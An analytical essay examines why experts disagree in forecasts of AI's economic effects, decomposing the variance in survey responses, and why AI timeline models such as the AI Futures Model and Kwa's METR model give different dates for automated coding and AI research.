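Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents read three descriptions, much like those in LEAP, of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shrinks years of research into months or days.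 The descriptions covered only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

Respondents gave probabilities for the three scenarios, then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They made one unconditional forecast, all things considered, and one forecast for each scenario, assuming it had happened. Questions about AI risk sometimes use conditional forecasts too. For annual GDP growth and several other outcomes, respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, but only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario.

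On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The median economist expected economic growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if progress had been rapid. The labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% after rapid progress. These are big changes, but the American economy has had growth and participation at those levels before.

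### Deriving the four components

Respondents gave no ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so Karger and colleagues merged them into one. They fitted a distribution to each person's percentiles, using a normal distribution for GDP growth. A person's unconditional forecast should be a mixture of their forecasts for the rapid and merged scenarios, weighted by the probability they gave each. The researchers could therefore work out the merged forecast from the unconditional and rapid ones.

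Let R equal 1 if progress is rapid and 0 otherwise. Splitting the variance by scenario gives

V[Y] = E[V[Y | R]] + V[E[Y | R]].

Applying the law again, this time by forecaster, splits each of these terms in two:

E[V[Y | R]] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V[E[Y | R, I] | R]]

V[E[Y | R]] = E[V[E[Y | R] | I]] + V[E[E[Y | R] | I]]

In the order in which they appear on the right, the four components are:

- uncertainty within scenarios: how unsure each forecaster is about the outcome even when told the scenario
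- disagreement within scenarios: how far forecasters' central estimates differ for the same scenario
- uncertainty over scenarios: how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
- disagreement over odds: how far forecasters differ about the scenarios' probabilities

The two components that concern which scenario occurs have a simpler form. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress, and let D be the difference between the panel's average outcome under rapid progress and its average outcome otherwise. Uncertainty over scenarios is D² × E[p(1 − p)], and disagreement over odds is D² × V[p]. Both are proportional to D², so they are small if the panel expects much the same economy with or without rapid progress, however much its members disagree about how fast AI will improve.

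### Two forecasters, by hand

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of GDP growth in 2030. The standard deviations are in brackets.

| Forecaster | Odds of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A gives that scenario four times the probability that B does, so A gets 80% of the weight in the panel's forecast for it, which is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. In the merged scenario, A's weight is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, and the panel's forecast is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. D is therefore 7.6 − 2.24 = 5.36 points, and D² is 28.7.

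| Component | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Uncertainty over scenarios | 28.7 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement over odds | 28.7 × 0.15² | 0.65 | 11% |

The total is 6.05, and the two components that depend on D make up 89% of it. Disagreement over odds is more than three times as large as disagreement within scenarios. A panel would look like this if its members differed mainly over the pace of AI.

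As with the walks between Nora's forecast and Karl's, the order of the splits affects the answer. The two kinds of disagreement add up to 14% of the variance when the analyst splits by scenario first. If the analyst splits by forecaster first, disagreement is the variance of the two overall forecasts (4.4% for A and 2.76% for B), and its share is 11%. The shares differ because A expects more growth than B under rapid progress and less growth otherwise. Those differences partly cancel in the overall forecasts, but a split by scenario counts both.

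### What the experts' forecasts gave

The real panel looks nothing like A and B. These are the shares for all 121 experts, economists and AI experts together, after some exclusions:

| Outcome | Standard deviation (points) | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty over scenarios | Disagreement over odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 1.5 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
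| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.2 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 4.0 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 6.8 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

For growth in 2050, most of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement between experts within scenarios accounts for about a quarter. Because variance is in squared units, that quarter corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.15 percentage points between the experts' central forecasts, which is large when the median growth forecast is below 3%.

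Disagreement exceeds uncertainty only in the row for participation in 2050. This pattern comes mostly from the AI experts, for whom disagreement within scenarios is 62% of the variance, compared with 40% for economists and 25% for superforecasters.

Disagreement over odds is tiny in every row. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about how soon such AI will exist. They present this as correcting the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as writing in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In Cunningham's view, forecasters mostly agree on how technology spreads and how far machines can replace people, but disagree about how good AI will get.

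### How much the odds could have mattered

We can estimate D from the published shares. The total variance of the experts' growth forecasts for 2050 is 2.243², or 5.03. The two components that depend on D make up 4.6% of that, or 0.23. If the experts' average odds of rapid progress are 14%, as they are among the economists, then D² is 0.23 / (0.14 × 0.86) and D is about 1.4 percentage points. On the same assumption, the experts' odds have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

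Because D is so small, disagreement over odds could not have been large. Even if the experts were as polarised as a 14% average allows, with 14% of them certain that progress will be rapid and the rest certain that it won't, disagreement over odds would make up the whole 4.6%. That is less than a fifth of the disagreement within scenarios.

Experts disagree about the pace of AI, even though the figure is tiny. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because the typical expert thinks that even AI that outperforms people at most tasks would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. Getting the experts to agree on the odds of rapid progress would therefore do almost nothing to reconcile their growth forecasts.

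The split would be different for a panel that expected more from AI. If D were about 13 points instead of 1.4, and the odds were as spread out as they are now, disagreement over the odds would be as large as disagreement within scenarios. People who expected growth that fast would probably also disagree more about its exact rate, so the true break-even point may be higher.

Two steps in the analysis may have lowered D. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance, although some experts had forecast well above that. The cap also reduces disagreement within the rapid scenario, so it could shift the comparison in either direction. They also had to drop respondents whose answers could not all be true together. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 25% chance, expect 6% growth in that case and 2.5% overall, and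 state an overall range with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Uncertainty about the scenario alone would give this person's forecast a variance of 4.1, but the stated range implies only 1.4. For growth in 2050, this check removed 16% of economists, 13% of AI experts and 41% of the public. It most easily excludes people who think rapid progress is likely and would greatly change the economy, and their forecasts would have raised D.

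### Higher odds in LEAP

An accidental test of all this comes from LEAP, which put an abridged version of the survey to its own panel between 9 February and 2 March 2026. LEAP's respondents thought rapid progress considerably more likely:

| Group | Median odds of rapid progress, Karger and colleagues | Median odds, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
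| General public | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from who took part or when they answered. Economists make up 57% of their experts and 23% of LEAP's, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the economists alone doubled their odds. Opinions were changing over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts and superforecasters about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Wording may also have contributed. LEAP's first wave asked for expected vote shares, and if the February wave did too, its figures are not quite odds.

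Whatever the cause, the median expert's probability of rapid progress was ten percentage points higher in LEAP than in the original survey. If D is 1.4, that should add 0.14 percentage points to expected growth. The median unconditional forecast for 2050 was 2.9% in the original survey and 3.0% in LEAP. The two panels contain different people, so the close match is partly luck, but the economic forecasts were almost the same even though the probability of rapid progress was twice as high in LEAP.

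### Disagreement in the merged scenario

The share for disagreement within scenarios is an average over the two scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be divided between them. Of the 26.3% for growth in 2050, the rapid scenario contributes 6.8 percentage points and the merged slow and moderate scenario contributes 19.5. For participation in 2050, the merged scenario contributes 42.7 of the 51.5 points. Experts differ more about outcomes in the rapid scenario than in the merged one, but the rapid scenario contributes less because they give it a small probability.

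Merging the slow and moderate scenarios blurs the study's distinction between disagreement about the pace of AI progress and disagreement about its effects. Two economists might agree that growth in 2050 will be 2.4% after slow progress and 3.0% after moderate progress, which are the experts' median forecasts, and both might give rapid progress a 14% chance. If one gives slow progress a 17% chance and the other gives it 60%, which are close to the quartiles among economists, their growth forecasts for the merged scenario will be about 2.9% and 2.6%. The method would count this gap as disagreement about AI's effects, although the two economists disagree only about its pace.

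The error is probably small for the panel as a whole. The median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Even if half the experts were sure of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, that gap would explain less than a tenth of the disagreement in the merged scenario. For AI experts, whose median forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.6% and 4.0%, the upper limit is about a third. Experts who see a wider gap than the median would raise these shares, but misplaced disagreement about pace is unlikely to overturn the result.

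A better candidate for explaining the 19.5% is disagreement about economic growth in general, which depends only partly on AI. In the slow scenario, where AI matters least, the middle half of experts' forecasts for growth in 2050 still ranges from 1.6% to 3.0%. That range is more than twice the gap between the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress. Economists explained their growth forecasts by citing ageing, immigration, trade wars and political instability as well as the spread of AI. An expert who is pessimistic about American demography will forecast low growth in every scenario, and the method counts that as disagreement about the effects of AI.

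A forecast can be written in a way that keeps these apart:

expected growth = baseline + odds of rapid progress × boost from rapid progress

Each forecast is a baseline plus the odds of rapid progress times the boost that progress would bring. For the invented forecaster A this is 2.0 + 0.4 × 6.0 = 4.4%, and for B it is 2.4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 2.76%. If we replace B's three values with A's one at a time and average over every order of replacement, the odds account for +1.44 points of the 1.64-point gap, the boost for +0.60 and the baseline for −0.40. Only the difference in the boost is a disagreement about the effects of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues collected the answers needed to split the gap this way for every pair of experts, or to compute the variance of the boost across the panel. Either calculation would test their conclusion more directly than the shares they report.

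The paper's abstract attributes the disagreement to beliefs about "highly capable AI systems". The evidence for this is the 6.8% from the rapid scenario, some of which is also baseline disagreement. That share is still more than twenty times the 0.3% for disagreement over odds, so the ranking holds, but most of the disagreement within scenarios comes from those in which AI has not overtaken people.

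### Scenarios that stop in 2030

Two respondents who assumed the same "rapid" scenario may also have pictured different AI capabilities, because each scenario bundled research, coding, creative work and robotics. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect is limited, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

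A different gap in the scenarios matters more for 2050: they describe AI at the end of 2030 but not over the following twenty years. In the post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. Bayesian Investor thought a delay of a couple of years would make little difference by 2050. In LEAP's February wave, the same forecaster put a 49% probability on rapid progress and expected growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11%.

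Another respondent might assume that AI stops improving in 2031. The two could give the same odds for every scenario and still differ greatly about 2050 because they expect different AI capabilities by then. The decomposition counts this as a disagreement about effects. Disagreement within scenarios rises from 15.5% of the variance in 2030 to 26.3% in 2050 for growth, and from 13.7% to 51.5% for participation. Some increase is natural over a longer horizon, but experts filling in the missing twenty years differently would also produce this pattern. The shares for 2030 don't have this problem, and Bayesian Investor finds it plausible that disagreement about 2030 is mostly about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

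Bayesian Investor doubts that capabilities and adoption can be told apart more than ten years ahead. New technology has usually spread slowly because existing firms must reorganise, retrain people and replace equipment. AI good enough to run new companies with few human employees could bypass much of that, so a forecast of how quickly AI spreads would depend on how capable it becomes. The respondents' explanations also support this doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that many of the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh any drag from demography or politics. Whether AI can do that is a question about AI as much as about economics.

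### The range that the panel left out

Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Thirty respondents came from a list of roughly 2,200 people who worked at AI companies, and Bayesian Investor suspects that those who expect the most from AI were the least willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire. Karger and colleagues also say that respondents may have relied too much on the historical charts in the survey, and that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI progress.

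Published forecasts cover a much wider range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them by how much growth AI adds each year. Daron Acemoglu's forecast is 0.07 percentage points. He assumes that about 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and their median is 0.68 points, nearly ten times as much. This disagreement is about economic evidence, which suggests that the economics is not settled.

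The estimates at the other end of the table are far higher than both. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate growth of about 18% a year if machines can do every task within 20 years, and a model from the research group Epoch AI gives about 30%. These estimates cover AI that takes over nearly all tasks, while Acemoglu's covers AI that takes over a few per cent of them, so no reading of his inputs produces numbers this high. If D were 18 points instead of 1.4, and odds were as spread out as in the survey, disagreement over odds would be about twice as large as the disagreement within scenarios that Karger and colleagues measured.

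Cunningham's claim and the survey's result can therefore both be right about the people they describe. The forecasts of modellers who think AI could multiply growth depend almost entirely on whether and when such AI arrives, but this matters very little to the forecasts of economists who expect 3.5% growth even after rapid progress. The Epoch AI model's lead author, Ege Erdil, falls between the two groups. Erdil does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, citing both a later expected date for such growth and doubts about the model.

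## Why AI timeline models give different dates

A survey records a forecast without the calculation behind it, so Karger and colleagues had to use patterns in the answers to infer why their experts disagreed. Some forecasters also publish the model that produced their forecast. Anyone can then change either its inputs or its structure, hold the other fixed, and see how far the date moves.

### Six climate models with the same inputs

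Climate economists worked out a systematic way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its inputs. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, compared six models that combine the world economy with the climate. The simplest has 25 equations for the whole planet, and the most elaborate includes a full simulation of the earth system. Each team ran its model on a grid of values around its own baseline, varying the same three inputs: population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles). Gillingham's group then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and ran all six formulas on a million random draws from the same probability distributions.

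For warming by 2100, the total standard deviation was 0.95 °C, while the standard deviation of the six models' average forecasts was only 0.26 °C. The study reports the second as a share of the first, 26%. Measured by variance, as for the economists' forecasts above, differences between the models account for only about 7% of the total. They matter much more for the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Only three of the models calculate it, and their medians range from about $2 to $18 because they use different equations for the damage from warming. The ratio of standard deviations there is 80%, or 64% of the variance.

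How much a model's structure mattered depended on the output. The models largely agreed on how emissions lead to warming, but not on how warming harms the economy, for which modellers had much less evidence.

Two of the study's warnings also apply to AI forecasts. The first is that models can agree because modellers revise them after comparing results. Gillingham and colleagues think this is probably why the forecasts of warming fell between 3.75 and 4.25 °C when each team used its own baseline inputs. The second is that the spread between models can understate uncertainty. For warming, it understated the total by a factor of almost four, so a narrow range of published AI dates may also understate how uncertain the date is.

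AI forecasters have only done this kind of comparison piecemeal. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the computing power that AGI would need and how far AI speeds up its own development, originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says this model and Cotra's 2020 model were both close on spending and hardware prices. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the true rate at about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and 200% a year by 59,000.

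### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is easier to examine closely because its builders publish their own settings, the adjustments they make afterwards and their reasons for each revision.

The central quantity is effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company doubles its effective compute if it trains with twice as many computations, or if it finds a method that reaches the same ability with half as many. The original version of the model uses METR's time horizon to connect effective compute with ability. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon the Automated Coder would need, then extends the trend in horizons to estimate the effective compute required.

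The rest of the first stage determines how quickly effective compute grows. The model takes as given projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. Software efficiency improves as people and AI systems write code and run experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better AI does more of the coding, which speeds up the software research that produces better AI.

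Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for its experiments. Progress then depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI has research taste equal to the best human researcher's, which makes it a "superhuman AI researcher". In the third stage, AI improves its own taste. With Lifland's settings, 38% of simulations reach a point where better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before, without more computing power. In the median simulation, a doubling driven only by taste takes 20% longer than the previous one.

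Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the time-horizon work, counts 33 parameters in the model. The AI Futures Project says only some of their values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each simulation draws a value for every parameter, and thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

### The same model with two people's settings

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model with different settings. At the end of 2025, both had a median doubling time of 5.5 months for the time horizon, but they disagreed about the horizon an Automated Coder would need at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo thought 3 years of human work would be enough, while Lifland's figure was 125 years.

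The second figure is 42 times the first, yet the dates were surprisingly close. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and the model's median with Lifland's settings was late 2030. Other settings differed too, so the requirement may not account for the whole year's difference.

A single parameter explains the difference. It sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the previous one. If the parameter is 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. If it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last, and the trend becomes superexponential, meaning that it curves upwards even on a chart where steady exponential growth is a straight line. As a simplified example, suppose the horizon starts at half an hour, which was about the level of the best models at the time for 80% success, and the first doubling takes 5.5 months. With 2,000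 working hours to a year, a horizon of 3 years of work is about 14 doublings away, and one of 125 years is about 19 away.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to 3 years of work | Months to 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 108 | 168 |
| The same length | 77 | 105 |
| 5% shorter | 56 | 68 |
| 10% shorter | 42 | 48 |

Five extra doublings add five years in the top row and about half a year in the bottom one. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5.5 / 0.1 = 55 months in total. So even a forecaster who required a horizon of a million years would give a date less than six months after Lifland's.

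The full model behaves the same way. When Kokotajlo reran it with a plain exponential trend and everything else unchanged, the predicted date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. One user of the model's public website set the same parameter to 1 and reported a date of 2042. The website's default requirement was Lifland's 125 years, rounded to 130, so the user probably started from Lifland's settings.

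| Settings | Doublings get easier | Doublings stay equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | late 2029 | 2034 |
| Lifland's | late 2030 | 2042 |

The 2042 figure is plausible, based on arithmetic rather than a rerun of the model. At a constant 5.5 months per doubling, Lifland's requirement would be met around September 2034. The model assumes that computing power and staff will grow much more slowly after 2030, so progress that would have taken under five years at today's pace takes twelve. Kokotajlo's date moves later for the same reason but by less, from 2032 at a constant pace to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Kwa proposes an alternative, estimates an even larger effect for this parameter, which could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

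In the table, the two forecasters' dates are one year apart if both accept that doublings get easier and eight years apart if both reject it. Both do accept it, so someone who compared only their published dates would conclude that they nearly agreed and miss most of their disagreement about an input.

### Whether a time horizon can become infinite

Much depends on this one parameter, which the AI Futures Project justifies by arguing that some future AI will outperform people on coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must reach infinity by some date, which an exponential never does.

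A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's post rejected this step. The physicist argued that a software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year projects already surpasses any individual. It doesn't need an infinite horizon, which no finite machine could have. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago and have kept improving at a steady rate. Another commenter pointed out that better computers helped engineers design better chips for decades without making Moore's law superexponential.

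Kokotajlo answered with a toy model. In it, the quality of a person's work starts low and climbs steeply with the time spent, while the quality of an AI's work starts higher and climbs more slowly. The AI does better on short tasks and the person on long ones, and the horizon is the task length at which the two lines cross. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 1 point an hour more than the AI does, the lines cross at 10 hours. If the AI improves until the person gains only 0.1 points an hour more, they cross at 100 hours. Once the AI gains as fast as the person, the lines never cross. The physicist replied that neither line is straight in reality, because extra time brings diminishing gains and eventually none.

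I think the physicist is right that "better than any person" does not require an infinite horizon, but this objection affects the required horizon as well as the trend. The physicist suspected that one month of work at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. Getting there from half an hour takes between eight and nine doublings. At a constant 5.5 months each, they take 46 months and end in late 2029. Kokotajlo reached the same date with a requirement 36 times as long and an accelerating trend. The two forecasts differ in the model's structure (the trend) and in one input (the requirement), but the accelerating trend offsets the longer requirement.

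### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The accelerating trend was already the most disputed part of the model that the group released with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In a long critique that summer, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, objected to the fixed rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had given general reasons to expect some acceleration but little reason to choose this curve, which forces the horizon to infinity on a set date and fits METR's past measurements badly when run backwards. The blogger also thought the model's treatment of speed-ups from AI before full automation had implausible implications for past progress, and found places where the simulation's code did not match the written description.

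titotal's wider point was that several quite different curves pass through the few data points available, so thousands of simulations of one of them give a false impression of rigour. Rough models are fine as long as nobody presents them as strong evidence.

Lifland replied on behalf of the forecasters, acknowledging some of the errors and correcting the documentation. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that without a flawed explicit model they would usually rely on an unstated one that nobody can check. The forecasters also defended acceleration on theoretical grounds.

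Both sides have a case. The explicit model allowed titotal to find the problems, and nobody can run an intuition backwards to see whether it fits the data. But work on the December 2025 model supported much of the criticism. While building it, the forecasters found that the old version had a bug in its speed-ups and an assumption they hadn't known they were making, which together had moved the date by up to two years.

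### From the model's date to the forecaster's date

The builders adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. The 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Kokotajlo's intuition favored an earlier date but mostly gave way to the model's.

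The final medians were therefore about two and a half years apart, while the model's results were one year apart. More than half of the disagreement came from judgement applied after the simulations, as it did for Lifland and Jurkovic earlier that year. Readers who change the parameters on the website would not see the effect of that judgement.

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and made the same kind of correction, lowering the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

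Adjusting for a model's unknown mistakes is reasonable, but those mistakes can make its date too early or too late, and the forecasters have mostly adjusted toward later dates. In December, Lifland cited the earlier model as a case where this had worked, because it had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder and Lifland had published 2030. By November 2026 the whole group expected a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If they are right, the 2025 model's date was already too late, and Lifland's correction made the error larger.

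### What changed at each revision

The published dates have moved later and then earlier. Each revision had a different cause.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid 2032 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
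| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first row surprises many people, who remember the forecast as 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world where superintelligence arrives during that year. The team chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 when the scenario came out, and put other team members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile. When the next model appeared, one reader complained that the forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2031. Part of that slip comes from comparing a most likely year with a median.

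#### December 2025: mostly structure

The AI Futures Project accounts for its own December revision in detail, using Lifland's settings and a superhuman coder in both versions. With every parameter at its median, the old model gave January 2027 if the trend accelerated and September 2028 if it did not. The new one gave December 2031, so the delay was five years or a little over three. For the five-year comparison the breakdown is:

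| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as a separate input | about 1 year |

The first and third rows change inputs, and the fourth changes the model's structure. The second row combines a missing cause with a bug. In the old model, if AI made research twice as fast, software improved twice as fast forever. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so a one-off boost to research effort loses its effect on the growth rate over time. The old model also overestimated how useful AI would be on the way to full automation. Roughly half of that overestimate came from the bug, and the other half came from filling in the values between the present and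 the milestone too optimistically.

Model structure, including errors in it, therefore accounts for about three of the five years. The forecasters say more broadly that better modelling changed their views more than any new evidence did. This breakdown changes one thing at a time, like the "walks" that banks use, so the exact split would probably depend on the order of the changes.

#### Early 2026: inputs

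Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the same model but changed its settings. It adopted METR's newer measurements, added three recently tested AI systems, and shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from 3 years to 1 after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In the constant-pace arithmetic, the faster doubling moves the date about 20 months earlier and the lower requirement moves it about 6 months earlier. The published median moved by about a year and a half.

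Kokotajlo had seen the faster trend in December but had not fully believed it. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning in 2024, and they could not keep expanding it so fast once it made up most of their training. If this explained the faster trend, the doubling time would soon return to its old value. The same data could also have meant that the trend was still exponential but had become steeper, or that the acceleration the model predicts had begun. Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential with a 4-month doubling time reaches the Automated Coder in 2030, within about a year of the accelerating trend with the older doubling time, so readers cannot tell from a 2030 forecast alone which trend its author expects.

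*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the scenario's figures, without using the model. It found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

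#### August 2026: a new anchor

By August, Lifland and colleagues saw two problems with time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend accelerates. The forecasters therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute required. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

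A model with three parameters illustrates the second method. In this model, uplift minus 1, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

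Estimates of uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. If the present value is 1.04, the same calculation gives April 2030, and if it is 4, September 2027. The least certain input therefore shifts the date by about two and a half years, compared with 21 years for the doubling parameter under the old anchor. The improvement comes from replacing an input nobody could determine with one people can at least debate using evidence.

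The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent methods would provide, because the same person set the parameters for all of them. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

#### November 2026: evidence the model had nearly ruled out

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had nearly ruled out such a value, so they had to decide what to do with it.

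A straight line through recent progress in research taste gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. A curve through employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid 2028. When the full model is restricted to simulated histories with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, the median is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than those histories usually have.

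Filtering keeps a model's structure and selects the input values that fit the evidence. This is sensible if the structure is sound and the forecasters only guessed some values wrong. If the structure is wrong, filtering still adjusts only the parameters. In the median simulated history that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of an ordinary human researcher in September 2026. Someone could test this claim, and if it is false, the February date loses much of its support.

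### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's model, published by METR in February 2026, is the closest thing to the climate modellers' test of structure. It uses no time horizons, allows no superexponential growth and does not treat research taste as a separate skill. It comes down to two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v × (log CS − log E) )

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of growth, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and computing power contribute, and β controls how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the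 tasks and v is how quickly automation then spreads.

When the parameters vary over plausible ranges, AI can do 99% of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation. The date depends most on β and the speed of automation. Raising β to 0.9 moves it to 2034. Slow automation moves it past 2036 only if software must become about 37 times more efficient for AI to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

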